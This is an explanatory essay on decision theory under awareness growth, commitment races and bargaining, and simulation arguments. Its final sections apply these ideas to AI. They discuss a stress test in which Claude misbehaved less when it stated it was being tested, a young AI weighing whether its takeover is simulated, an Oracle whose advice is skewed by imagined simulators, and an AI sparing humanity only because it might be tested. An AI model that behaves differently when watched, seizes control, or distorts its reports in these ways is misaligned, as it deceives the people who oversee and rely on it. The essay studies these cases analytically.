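Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility that the prior left out. Updating can't produce it, because updating only moves probability among possibilities the agent already recognises. Halpern and Piermont (2020) point out in *Dynamic Awareness* that conditioning is the standard way to handle evidence when everyone is aware of every possibility, but that it is far from clear how beliefs should change when someone becomes aware of something new.

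A popular answer is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as a formula. Let π₀ be the agent's probabilities before the discovery and π₁ its probabilities afterwards. For any two events E and F that the agent had already thought of:

- π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and sun 0.4, then realises it might hail and gives hail 0.2. Rain and sun share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio, so rain gets 0.48 and sun gets 0.32. The rule doesn't determine how much hail should get. Some philosophers also deny that the old ratio must always stay the same, because the discovery may bear on how likely rain is relative to sun. For example, someone who has just thought of hail may realise that the clouds look stormy, which favours rain.

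*Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post by Macé, Clifton and Kollin from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two ways an updateless agent could respond to awareness growth. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores it and sticks to its plan. An open-mindedly updateless agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that ranks highest under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

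The open-minded agent revises its prior when it thinks of something new, but not when it observes evidence. If it heard about the lizards, it would add them to its prior and wouldn't remove them even after fifty years on Earth. The closed-minded agent has a different problem, because its plan may stop making sense. A player who learns halfway through a board game that the rules forbid their planned move can no longer use the plan to decide what to do.

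### Alice, the predictor and the possibility she missed

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Macé and colleagues use a version in which Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor moves first, having perfectly foreseen how Alice would respond to either move, and chooses the move that will turn out best for itself. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

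Once the predictor has dared, Alice loses less by swerving. An updateful Alice would therefore swerve, so the predictor dares and she gets −1. An updateless Alice adopts the policy of daring no matter what the predictor does. The predictor foresees that daring would cause a crash, so it swerves and Alice gets 0.

Suppose that some predictors dare whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call these predictors "crazy", though they needn't be irrational. They might enjoy crashing, or they might have committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered. If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, always daring is worth −10c and swerving in response to a dare is worth −1, so always daring is better only if c is below 1/10.

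Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She adopts the policy of always daring, and then the predictor dares. Her prior implies that this can't happen, and the surprise makes her think of crazy predictors.

| What Alice does after the surprise | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Prior value if c = 0.5 | Prior value if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to daring | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
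| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A closed-minded Alice dares whatever c is. An open-minded Alice asks what c should have been from the start. If her answer is 0.5, she swerves. If it is 0.05, she dares, even though she can tell that she is about to crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so this one must be crazy. An updateful Alice would swerve in both cases. Open-mindedness therefore lets Alice correct a prior that left out a possibility, but she still acts on the corrected prior even when the evidence has superseded it.

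The table shows 0 for a normal predictor facing a daring Alice because that predictor does not dare against her. If Alice is open-minded and would set c at 0.5, a normal predictor can exploit her. It foresees that a dare will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would get. Macé and colleagues show that no updateless agent can both always follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation.

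Macé and colleagues also define a compromise, an agent that is open-minded unless revising its policy would let someone exploit it. In this game, the compromise has Alice dare even if she thinks half of all predictors are crazy, so she crashes into any crazy predictor she meets. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept the exploitation. The payoffs support this choice, since at c = 0.5 Alice gives up 1 in half of cases to avoid losing 10 in the other half. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors all along would have made the same concession.

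### Whether a revisable commitment binds anyone

An open-minded Alice is less consistent over time. She planned to dare but ends up swerving, although her preferences haven't changed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists dynamic consistency, which a closed-minded Alice has, among the conditions of Good's theorem. An open-minded agent therefore can't assume that free information will do it no harm. Alice, for example, does worse against a normal predictor because she has learned that crazy ones exist.

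In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that a commitment in the game of Chicken is useful because the driver can't take it back, so allowing any way to revoke it loses value. A reply argued that an agent who allows this loses no expected value, judged by the prior she should have had, because she is deferring to a version of herself that has thought of more possibilities.

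Both points seem right, since they concern different things. Alice is bound to a way of ranking plans rather than to daring, and it forbids her to swerve merely because the predictor has dared. How much this restrains her depends on the value she gives c, which she sets while a car is speeding towards her. She therefore has a strong motive to decide that c should have been 11% and not 9%. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help, because it leaves the probability of the new possibility open.

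Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent should have principles for assigning priors to any list of possibilities, and apply them whenever the list grows, but they don't say which principles. If Alice settled on her principles before the game, a predictor can work out what she will do, and her commitment has some force. If she invents them during the game, her open-mindedness may be hard to distinguish from ordinary updating.

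Alice could also allow in advance for things she hasn't thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete. For each act a, the agent gives some weight ξ(a) to outcomes it can't foresee, and it values those outcomes at v\*. The value of the act is then:

- ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value by the agent's present beliefs)

By Alice's original beliefs, committing to dare is worth 0. If she gives unforeseen outcomes a weight of 0.2 and values them at −6, committing is worth −1.2. Staying ready to swerve is worth −1 if she expects no surprises from it, so she never commits. Allowing for unforeseen outcomes in this way may prevent some rash commitments. As noted in the reply to the same reader, it doesn't determine what Alice should do if she does commit and later thinks of the specific possibility.

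People face a similar question about contracts. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people might make now about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI). One proposal is that the parties let a later arbiter void a deal if one of them reasoned poorly even given what they could have known at the time. The arbiter would have to distinguish poor reasoning, where releasing the party resembles open-mindedness, from mere regret at having lost, where releasing them would be updateful.

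Some deals would be impossible if the winner could always walk away. Forethought imagines two great powers, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources while the other is left with 1. If each values resources by their logarithm, this gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, so both would much prefer a guaranteed 5,000. But once it is clear who will win, the winner has no selfish reason to share. The powers therefore have to make the deal before they know who will win, and it has to bind the winner afterwards, though it needn't stay binding if it turns out that one side had overlooked something important.

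### Commitment races

Alice's predictor always foresees her policy, so she knows it will respond to her commitment. But when both sides can commit, each wants to do so before it learns what the other has done. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) argues that this can drive agents to commit far too early. The argument is about consequentialists, meaning agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, even if the other party made the threat for that very reason. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then does better to swerve.

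Suppose two agents have $100 to divide. Each can commit to taking $80 before finding out whether the other has committed, or can wait and see.

| | Other waits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Wait | $50 | $20 |

If the agent thinks the other will commit with probability q, committing is worth $80 × (1 − q) and waiting is worth $50 − $30 × q. Committing is better when q is below 0.6. Two agents that each put q at 0.3 expect $56 from committing and $41 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing. Accurate beliefs reduce the damage but may not prevent it. If each agent commits 60% of the time and both know this, neither can do better by changing, yet they still lose the whole $100 36% of the time.

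One of Kokotajlo's readers noted that a commitment has no influence on someone who doesn't know about it, so a driver in a game of Chicken could wear a blindfold to avoid being swayed by an opponent who throws out their steering wheel. But refusing to look is also a commitment, and the drivers can crash if they both do it.

The race to commit is really about how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, not about clock time. An agent can gain this knowledge just by thinking. If it works out that its rival is bound to be aggressive, it has learned of the rival's commitment, and may give way, without observing anything. Wei Dai lists this among the unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. The obvious remedy is for agents to be updateless about the results of their own reasoning too, but he says it isn't clear how to make that work.

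Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, models a similar contest, in which two players can commit to demands and both get nothing if the demands are incompatible. When they bargain only once, neither ever commits to less than the whole amount in equilibrium. When they bargain repeatedly and past agreements shape the status quo, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to equal shares almost every time, provided that committing itself reduces their payoffs only slightly. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Neither result gives much reason to expect agreement between agents that meet once and know little of each other.

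Agents can clash even if both mean to be fair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, and when they meet years later they go to war because they define "fair" differently. One uses Nash's bargaining rule, which Demski applied to Omega's repeated requests. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

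The two definitions may differ only slightly. Suppose that B values its share of some resource in proportion to its size, and that A values a share a at √a, so each extra unit matters less to A the more it has. Nash's rule maximises √a × (1 − a), which gives A 33.3% and B 66.7%. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets √a equal to 1 − a, which gives A 38.2% and B 61.8%. If A insists on 38.2% and B insists on 66.7%, they fight because their demands exceed the resource by 4.9%, and each thinks the other is the bully.

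### What open-mindedness does for a race

Open-minded agents could avoid some of these clashes. If A had committed to its rule only because it had never thought of Nash's rule, it could reconsider after learning of Nash's. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks the main problem remains. Two updateless agents may each have thought of every fair division and still refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, because an agent that adjusts to its rival's demands gives the rival a reason to demand more. They are then playing simultaneous Chicken, and each will dare if, under its prior, the other is likely enough to swerve.

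Kokotajlo goes further and argues that open-mindedness gives rivals a new incentive to race. A rival can adopt an outlandish strategy that the agent has never considered. When the agent finds out, it adds the strategy to its prior, perhaps with a lot of weight, and concludes that it should have planned to give in. The reply was that the only incentive this gives others is to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know from the start.

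That answer works if the facts don't depend on how the agent responds. In Alice's game, a fixed proportion of predictors are crazy, and she is better off knowing about them. But if predictors can choose to become crazy, more of them will once they learn that drivers like Alice swerve when they discover a crazy predictor. When she sets c, she then has to consider what behavior her rule will encourage. Agents with no gaps in their awareness face the same difficulty in a race.

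### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless reasoning with Demski, told Yudkowsky that no rule settles how far an agent's acts should depend on what it learns. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who goes straight only if the other swerves will never crash, but anyone who knows this will go straight and force that driver to swerve. A driver who goes straight whatever the other does can't be exploited this way, but will crash into anyone with the same policy. The best policy depends on what the other driver is like, so a driver choosing one has to rely on a prior about other drivers.

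Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises for that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, a rival can exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent made the decision beforehand, and so by its prior. In the $100 game, two agents that both reason correctly can choose differently because their priors differ. One that puts q at 0.3 should commit, and one that puts it at 0.7 should wait, since waiting is then worth $29 and committing only $24.

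Soto accepted Yudkowsky's reply that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, but two such agents can still clash. In the $100 game, each agent that puts q at 0.3 could read the other's commitment without fear. It would get nothing, though, because it decided in advance that this information wouldn't change its demand.

Similar priors aren't enough to prevent this, because those two agents have identical priors and both are wrong. They would do better if each also knew that the other reasoned exactly as it did. An agent that treated its choice as determining both agents' choices would compare $0 for committing with $50 for waiting, and wait. The hope that updateless agents will coordinate seems to depend on this kind of similarity, which DiGiovanni doubts will be common. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model their situation differently, notice different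 evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

Soto also questions the assumption that sufficiently intelligent agents will find a way to cooperate. Greater intelligence makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat an equally intelligent copy of oneself. As agents become more intelligent, they get better both at cooperating and at tricking each other into taking a smaller share. Soto argues only that nobody has shown that cooperation will prevail, not that trickery will.

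### Refusing to reward a commitment

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two people have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree, and one commits to demanding $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person demanding $6 would then get, on average, slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, the share Yudkowsky considers fair, so nobody gains by making the demand.

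In the $100 game, an agent following the same rule accepts a demand for $80 with a probability just below 50/80 = 62.5%. Let q be the probability that the other agent commits. If both agents follow the rule whenever they wait, committing is worth a little less than $50 × (1 − q), while waiting is worth $50 × (1 − q) plus about $12.50 × q. Waiting is better for every q, so the agents no longer need to agree about how likely the other is to commit, and neither has a reason to race to commit first.

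The rule requires only rough agreement about what is fair. In the example with two definitions of fairness, suppose B demands 66.7%. A thinks B's fair share is 61.8%, so A accepts with a probability just below 0.618 / 0.667, or about 93%. They fail to agree roughly 7% of the time, whereas two agents that each insisted on their own definition would always fail.

Both sides also have to expect the rule. When an agent faces an $80 demand, refusing forfeits $20 and doesn't undo the demand. Refusing makes sense only as part of a policy that discourages such demands, which works only if the other party foresees it. DiGiovanni raises this point against anyone who plans to commit to fair terms and expects others to adapt. You aren't making your policy depend on theirs, because that would let them exploit you, so you need a reason to be confident that they will make theirs depend on yours.

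Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about ideally rational agents, but worried that the AI systems people actually build may follow textbook theories under which they would give in to a committed opponent. Dai was less confident that a solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer to one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he couldn't resolve a basic structural issue, and said he had been describing properties that a solution would need.

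*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes a way to limit the losses from small misjudgements. Each side commits to a share, and to a graded penalty for overlap, before looking at what the other has claimed. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share, x, then satisfies x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x), so x = 47. Each side therefore ends up three points below an even split for claiming one point too many. If both claimed 60%, the same rule would leave each with 20%.

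The post's writer later found a possibly fatal flaw. Each side would do better to add an exception for opponents who made themselves immovable before knowing that anyone would make such an exception. Giving in to those opponents doesn't encourage more of them, because they didn't act in response to it. But if everyone adds the exception, becoming immovable blindly is advantageous after all, and the race may start again.

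### Making the clash less costly

The remaining approach changes the stakes without settling the dispute over demands. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study agreements to replace a game with another that has the same strategic structure but better outcomes for everyone. For example, two drivers might agree to play Chicken with every loss halved, so that a driver loses 0.5 by swerving alone and 5 in a crash. A driver facing an opponent who might be crazy still prefers daring only when c is below 1/10, because the expected payoffs of daring and swerving, −5c and −0.5, are exactly half of the old values. The drivers should therefore expect to play the new game as they would have played the old one, and to lose half as much.

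Of the remedies, this one depends least on the drivers having similar priors, because neither has to concede who would have won. A driver who expects to win and a driver who expects a crash can both accept it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies the idea for players that submit computer programs able to read one another's code. It allows the players to hold inaccurate beliefs about which programs the others will submit, whereas most earlier work on such games assumed that the players were already in equilibrium.

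Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that safe Pareto improvements become available in many more randomly generated games if players can also destroy some of their own payoffs, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. Soto says a newly built AI system could safely learn about these improvements before it commits to anything. But the players must be able to jointly and credibly commit to the new game, and they must do so before either has locked in a response to the old one.

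## What an agent can infer about whether it is simulated and by whom

An agent in Newcomb's problem can suspect that it is the predictor's simulation because it knows there is a predictor. An agent without a predictor needs another reason to doubt that it lives in base reality, the level of reality that is not a simulation. The best-known reason is an argument about how many simulated people there are likely to be.

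### Bostrom's argument

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Even at the upper estimate, one such computer could run a million of these "ancestor-simulations" every second.

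Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive long enough to build such computers, f_I the fraction of those survivors that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then:

- f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If one civilisation in 100 survives long enough to be able to simulate its ancestors, one survivor in 100 is interested in doing so, and each interested civilisation runs a million simulations, then about 99% (100/101) of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Since the number of simulations could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive that long, almost none of the survivors run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone with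 experiences like ours is simulated. He suggests dividing one's credence roughly evenly among the three.

Concluding "I am probably simulated" from the third possibility requires a further principle. Bostrom says that if you know x% of people are simulated, and you have no information about whether your own experiences are more typical of simulated people or of the others, your credence in being simulated should be x%. He compares this to learning that x% of the population carries a genetic sequence with no noticeable effects. Until you take a test, you should think it x% likely that you carry it.

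A common objection to the simulation argument is that its figures for computing power come from physics, which people learn by observing the world around them. If that world is a simulation, their observations may show little about the computers in base reality. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that if we aren't simulated, our observations are about base reality and the argument works as before. If we are, simulations evidently exist, and he counts the third possibility as true, although one simulation wouldn't show that almost everyone is in one. This reply defends the claim that one of the three possibilities holds, but it doesn't help decide which.

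### Thomas's expected ratio

In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) argues directly that we are probably simulated. He agrees that evidence about the actual ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is hard to get. If you discovered that people in your world were running billions of simulations, you would learn the overall ratio only if your world were base reality. He therefore asks what ratio you should expect *supposing you are not simulated*. If you are not, ordinary evidence about computers and human motives is evidence about base reality. The argument also requires only that the expected ratio be high, which it can be even if the actual ratio is very probably zero.

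Thomas considers a reference class R, the people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. His main assumption, Calibration, is that if you knew only that you were in R, and that R contained r simulated people for every unsimulated one, the odds that you were simulated would be r to 1. From this he proves:

- Odds(simulated : unsimulated, given R) ≥ E[ratio in R, given R and that you are unsimulated]

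Suppose that, if you are unsimulated, there is a 99% chance that nobody ever simulates people like you and a 1% chance that there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the odds that you are simulated are at least 10,000 to 1.

| Possibility | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| No simulations, and you are unsimulated | 99 |
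| A million to one, and you are unsimulated | 1 |
| A million to one, and you are simulated | 1,000,000 |

We suppose that the first two weights are in the ratio 99 to 1, and calibration makes the third weight a million times the second. If the second weight is 1, the two weights for being unsimulated add up to 100, and the weight for being simulated is 1,000,000. The odds of being simulated are therefore "at least" 10,000 to 1, where "at least" allows for other ways you may be simulated, for example in a world where nobody in base reality resembles you.

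The result depends heavily on what the 1% means. Suppose you give a 1% probability to the world with many simulations *before* considering who you are in it, and then divide that 1% equally among its inhabitants, as a halfer would. Nearly all of them are simulated, so supposing that you are unsimulated lowers that world's probability to about one in 100 million. Thomas's theorem still holds, but the expected ratio is only about 0.01, and the odds of your being simulated are only 1 to 99. His reading of the 1% is natural, because people who forecast the future of computing usually take for granted that the world is as it seems. A halfer can reply that their forecasts should change once they make that assumption explicit.

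### Whether the rest of one's evidence matters

Thomas's last premise, Admissibility, is that what you know about yourself, beyond the fact that you live on something like twenty-first-century Earth, is mostly irrelevant. Taking it into account must not much reduce the odds that you are simulated, and leaving it out must not much reduce the ratio you would expect if you weren't simulated. In a summary of the paper, Riley Harris gives the colour of your socks as an example of a detail that hardly matters.

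In *Are You a Sim?*, a response to Bostrom, the philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that someone with particular information about whether they belong to a group should rely on it rather than on how common the group is. One of his examples of such information is knowing that one has eyeballs. Thomas takes a possible reply from Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers: people in a rich enough simulation have eyeballs too, because their word "eyeballs" refers to the organs people have in their world.

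Thomas thinks a harder case is our apparent knowledge that the universe is more than ten billion years old and has been mostly lifeless. Simulators would need fewer resources to make a world look like that than to simulate all the empty space. If R includes only people whose worlds really are vast and mostly lifeless, few simulated people belong to it and the expected ratio falls. If R isn't restricted this way, it omits relevant evidence and Admissibility fails.

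Thomas first suggests that our evidence includes only how things *appear*, which can be the same in a simulation. He also suggests that we may not be in a position to *know* that the universe is mostly lifeless, since appearances alone make it very likely that we are simulated. Or perhaps an unsimulated person does know this, but someone who might be mistaken could still reasonably doubt it. He doesn't commit to any of these, but he points out that a modest failure of Admissibility makes little difference when the expected ratio is extremely high. In the example above, you would need evidence 10,000 times as likely for an unsimulated person as for a simulated one to bring the odds down to even.

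Learning that your world contains simulations can also make it more likely that you are not simulated. Bostrom wrote in a 2003 paper that if humans went on to run ancestor-simulations, we would have to conclude that we were simulated ourselves. Thomas disagrees, and gives an example in which base reality runs 100 simulated worlds and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds contain simulations. If you count the worlds equally, your chance of being in base reality is 1 in 10,101, but it rises to 1 in 101 if you learn that your world contains simulations. If you learn only that a laboratory *appears* to be running them, the effect is unclear, because it depends on whether simulated people see such laboratories more often than unsimulated people do.

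### Schwarz's case against

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Schwarz (2026) is moderately confident that he isn't in a simulation, because he thinks simulation scenarios are less probable before considering any evidence and fit his evidence less well.

Schwarz's first reason is that we already dismiss many possibilities that fit everything we have observed. For example, the world might carry on as usual until tomorrow and then turn into plum jam, or he might be Napoleon on a battlefield, hallucinating an afternoon of typing in a café. Observation can't rule these out, so anyone who ignores them must have given them a very low prior. Schwarz says the same about simulations. If simulated tables and trees aren't real, a simulation resembles the Napoleon case. Chalmers argues that they would be real. Schwarz isn't convinced, but he says that even if Chalmers is right, there would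 be a hidden second layer of reality, which we should take no more seriously than the possibility that the café is full of undetectable angels.

Schwarz's second reason is that most programs that generate experiences would generate poorer and more chaotic ones than his own. He sees no basis for assuming that simulators exist and want their subjects to have rich experiences, since a computer in the outer universe might have formed by chance. This reason has little force against Thomas, because everyone in Thomas's reference class has an ordinary-seeming life on Earth. Thomas also needs only the simulations that people like us might run, and we know something about such people's motives.

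Schwarz also argues that simulation arguments undermine themselves, by comparing them to an argument about Boltzmann brains, which are observers that form by chance and exist briefly, with false memories of an orderly past. Suppose physics implies that vastly more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people have your experiences. If you are equally likely to be any of these observers, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. But the same physics implies that you live on a planet, which no Boltzmann brain does. You must give up either your trust in physics or the assumption that you are equally likely to be any of these observers, and Schwarz gives up the assumption.

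*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) supports part of this by arguing that a reasoner with no initial bias towards some hypotheses over others would have to conclude that it was probably a Boltzmann brain, even if the universe contained none. So anyone who learns from experience must already give low priors to some hypotheses that fit the evidence. But this doesn't show that simulation hypotheses should get low priors, because the inhabitants of a simulation with stable laws can predict what will happen next by observing it.

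Thomas's argument largely avoids undermining itself, because he relies on physics only under the supposition that we aren't simulated. His dispute with Schwarz is therefore about Calibration. Suppose Schwarz gives each simulated life a small weight w relative to an unsimulated one. His odds of being simulated in the worked example become 10,000 × w, so if w is one in a million, he is 100 times more likely to be unsimulated. But if there were a 1% chance that someone ran Bostrom's planet-sized computer for a year at a million simulations a second, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated lives would be about 300 billion, and the same w would give odds of about 300,000 to 1 that he is simulated.

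To avoid this, Schwarz has to assign a low probability to simulation scenarios as a group, however many simulated people there are, and apparently he does. Bostrom considers a series of worlds in which 98%, 99%, 99.9% and eventually all people are simulated, so that in the last world you are certainly simulated. On Schwarz's view, your credence that you are simulated stays low until the last world and then jumps to certainty. It seems more natural for it to rise gradually as the simulated fraction approaches 100%.

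Schwarz grants that if Chalmers is right about tables and trees, someone could consistently believe the simulation hypothesis on empirical grounds. He still finds the hypothesis implausible. He concedes that his own argument begs the question against anyone who believes we are simulated, but doesn't think he owes a sceptic more than that.

### A new AI system that asks who made it

Suppose a newly built AI system knows only what its makers have given it to read. It can apply Thomas's method by first supposing that it isn't simulated, in which case its reading describes base reality. It then estimates how many simulated systems in its position somebody will run for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio may be higher than it is for people, because deceiving a system that receives only text takes fewer resources. Simulators would need to supply the text, but not a body or a planet.

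Schwarz's argument works less well for this system than for a person. The system may have read that developers routinely test AI models in artificial settings. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes stress tests in which researchers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assess before acting whether it was in a test. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. Schwarz's argument is no reason to dismiss the hypothesis that one's inputs are a test by human developers, because that hypothesis involves no hidden layer of reality. His argument does apply to the further hypothesis that the developers are themselves simulated.

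An agent that concludes it is simulated still has to work out who is simulating it. Bostrom says it is unclear how to estimate whether the simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. Ancestor-simulations are the easiest case because they contain people like the simulators' own ancestors.

As Habdank notes, how an agent should act if it believes it is simulated depends on the simulation's purpose. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people who might be simulated should, other things equal, be more entertaining and care less about others. Habdank instead proposes to teach AI systems that the world is a simulation run for humanity's development, so the simulators want people protected. The system would have no evidence for either purpose.

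### Matolcsi's two thirds

In an exchange about his 2024 post, Matolcsi gave a simple example of how a young AI might reason. Suppose evolved life keeps control of its AI half the time and, whenever it does, later runs two simulations of its own past in which the AI takes over instead. For every two civilisations in base reality, one unsimulated AI and two simulated ones then take over. An AI that takes over and knows only these facts should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

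More generally, if evolved life keeps control with probability p and then runs n simulations, the probability that the AI is simulated is np / (np + 1 − p). With p at 0.1 and n still at 2, it falls to about 18%. The calculation counts only AIs that take over. An AI that doesn't yet know whether it is one of these must also count the unsimulated AI that stays under control, which makes the probability in the original example 1/2.

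A real AI would know much more about its world, such as the strength of gravity, how many eyes its makers have and what their leader is called. Matolcsi argues that this knowledge shouldn't change the answer, because as far as the AI can tell, each detail is equally likely in a simulation and in base reality. If a set of details has a one-in-a-billion chance in either case, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

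One reader replied that an AI with a good prior should be able to judge whether it was the kind of AI that would arise in base reality or the kind found only in simulations. If simulators don't know exactly which AIs evolved species tend to build, their simulations will contain too many of some kinds and too few of others. Suppose an AI starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of being simulated, then notices ten independent details, each twice as common in base reality as in simulations. Together the details shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to 512 to 1 against.

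Matolcsi answered that the simulators could make worlds in which the AI couldn't tell. At worst, they could let life evolve on real planets and watch until it built an AI. Another participant, who doubted the argument overall, agreed that simulators would discard any AI that could easily tell. An AI might still be able to tell, because simulators can remove only the details they know to be unrealistic, and an AI cleverer than they are may notice others. But it would also need to know how common each detail is in base reality, which is hard to learn from inside a single world. If it has no idea whether a detail is more common in simulations or outside them, the detail should leave its estimate of the odds that it is simulated roughly unchanged.

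The example also assumes that only evolved life runs simulations. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that an AI that had taken over could run its own, to reassure young AIs like its past self that they were free to pursue their goals. Suppose humans have a 0.1% chance of keeping control and would then run a million simulations, while an AI that took over would run 100,000. On average, humans run 1,000 simulations and AIs run 99,900. A young AI in this situation is almost certainly simulated, but the chance that humans are running the simulation is only about 1%.

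### The Oracle and its imagined simulators

In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, Matolcsi describes how beliefs of this kind could mislead people who rely on an AI for advice. In the example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent system that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. When a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

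By ordinary reasoning, humans would win the war and the President would approve. But the Oracle reasons that simulating it at an important moment would take few resources, so simulated Oracles answering this question may far outnumber real ones. Someone might run such simulations to influence the predictions of a real Oracle that can't tell whether it is simulated. The Oracle guesses that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so they would show a simulated Oracle an approving President if it had favoured giving in and a disapproving one if it had favoured war. It therefore predicts that giving in will lead to approval.

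Suppose there are 999 simulated Oracles for each real one, and that in the real case the President would approve of war with probability 0.9 and of giving in with probability 0.2.

| Decision | Approval if the Oracle is real | Approval if it is simulated | The Oracle's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 90% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Give in | 20% | 100% | 99.92% |

The simulators may not exist, but the Oracle gives in to them because it imagines them, much as simulators inside a Solomonoff prior could influence someone who uses it. Matolcsi thinks his version contains the main idea without the mathematics of program lengths.

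He says the main mistake is asking for probabilities. Far more depends on the decision if the Oracle is real, so people should weigh each outcome by what is at stake. If the real decision affects a million planets and each simulated one affects the equivalent of one planet, war scores 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and giving in scores 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 999 = 200,999. War scores higher even though the simulated Oracles outnumber the real one.

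Matolcsi applies the same rule to himself and bets mostly as though he lived in base reality. When he wrote the post, he thought he was probably in a small simulation that would soon end, because simulators might take a special interest in people thinking about simulations. He thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky, but he would have refused a $100 bet on seeing it because money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end.

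This is close to what an updateless agent does anyway, since it doesn't need to decide which of its possible positions it is in. But one reader objected that working out the stakes still requires a prior over worlds, and Matolcsi admits that he has no good answer for selfish agents. For example, an Oracle that cares only about its own future observations would have no reason to give the million planets extra weight.

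Another reader argued that the Oracle knows nothing about what its simulators want, so any aim they might have is as likely as its opposite. Matolcsi replied that nearly all simulators would like humanity to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves them. That answer supports one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't explain how the Oracle knows that the simulators favour the aliens. Matolcsi agrees that this part is speculative.

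### Refusing in advance to revise the credence

A forum post, *Alignment by default*, proposes that a superintelligent AI would refuse to lower its credence that it is simulated. In the post's example, an AI could use all the Sun's light, and leaving enough for Earth would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of it. The AI may be in a simulation that tests whether it spares its creators. According to the post, the testers couldn't trust an AI that lowered its credence when it found evidence that it was real, because it would find such evidence as soon as it was released. The AI would therefore commit beforehand to ignoring that evidence.

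Suppose the AI assigns a probability of one in a million to being in such a test, and values passing as much as its whole income. Sparing humanity is then worth far more to it than the light it gives up by doing so. If it later finds evidence that is a million times as likely in base reality as in a test, its credence falls to about one in a trillion, and sparing humanity is no longer worth the light. An AI that had refused to revise its credence would still spare humanity.

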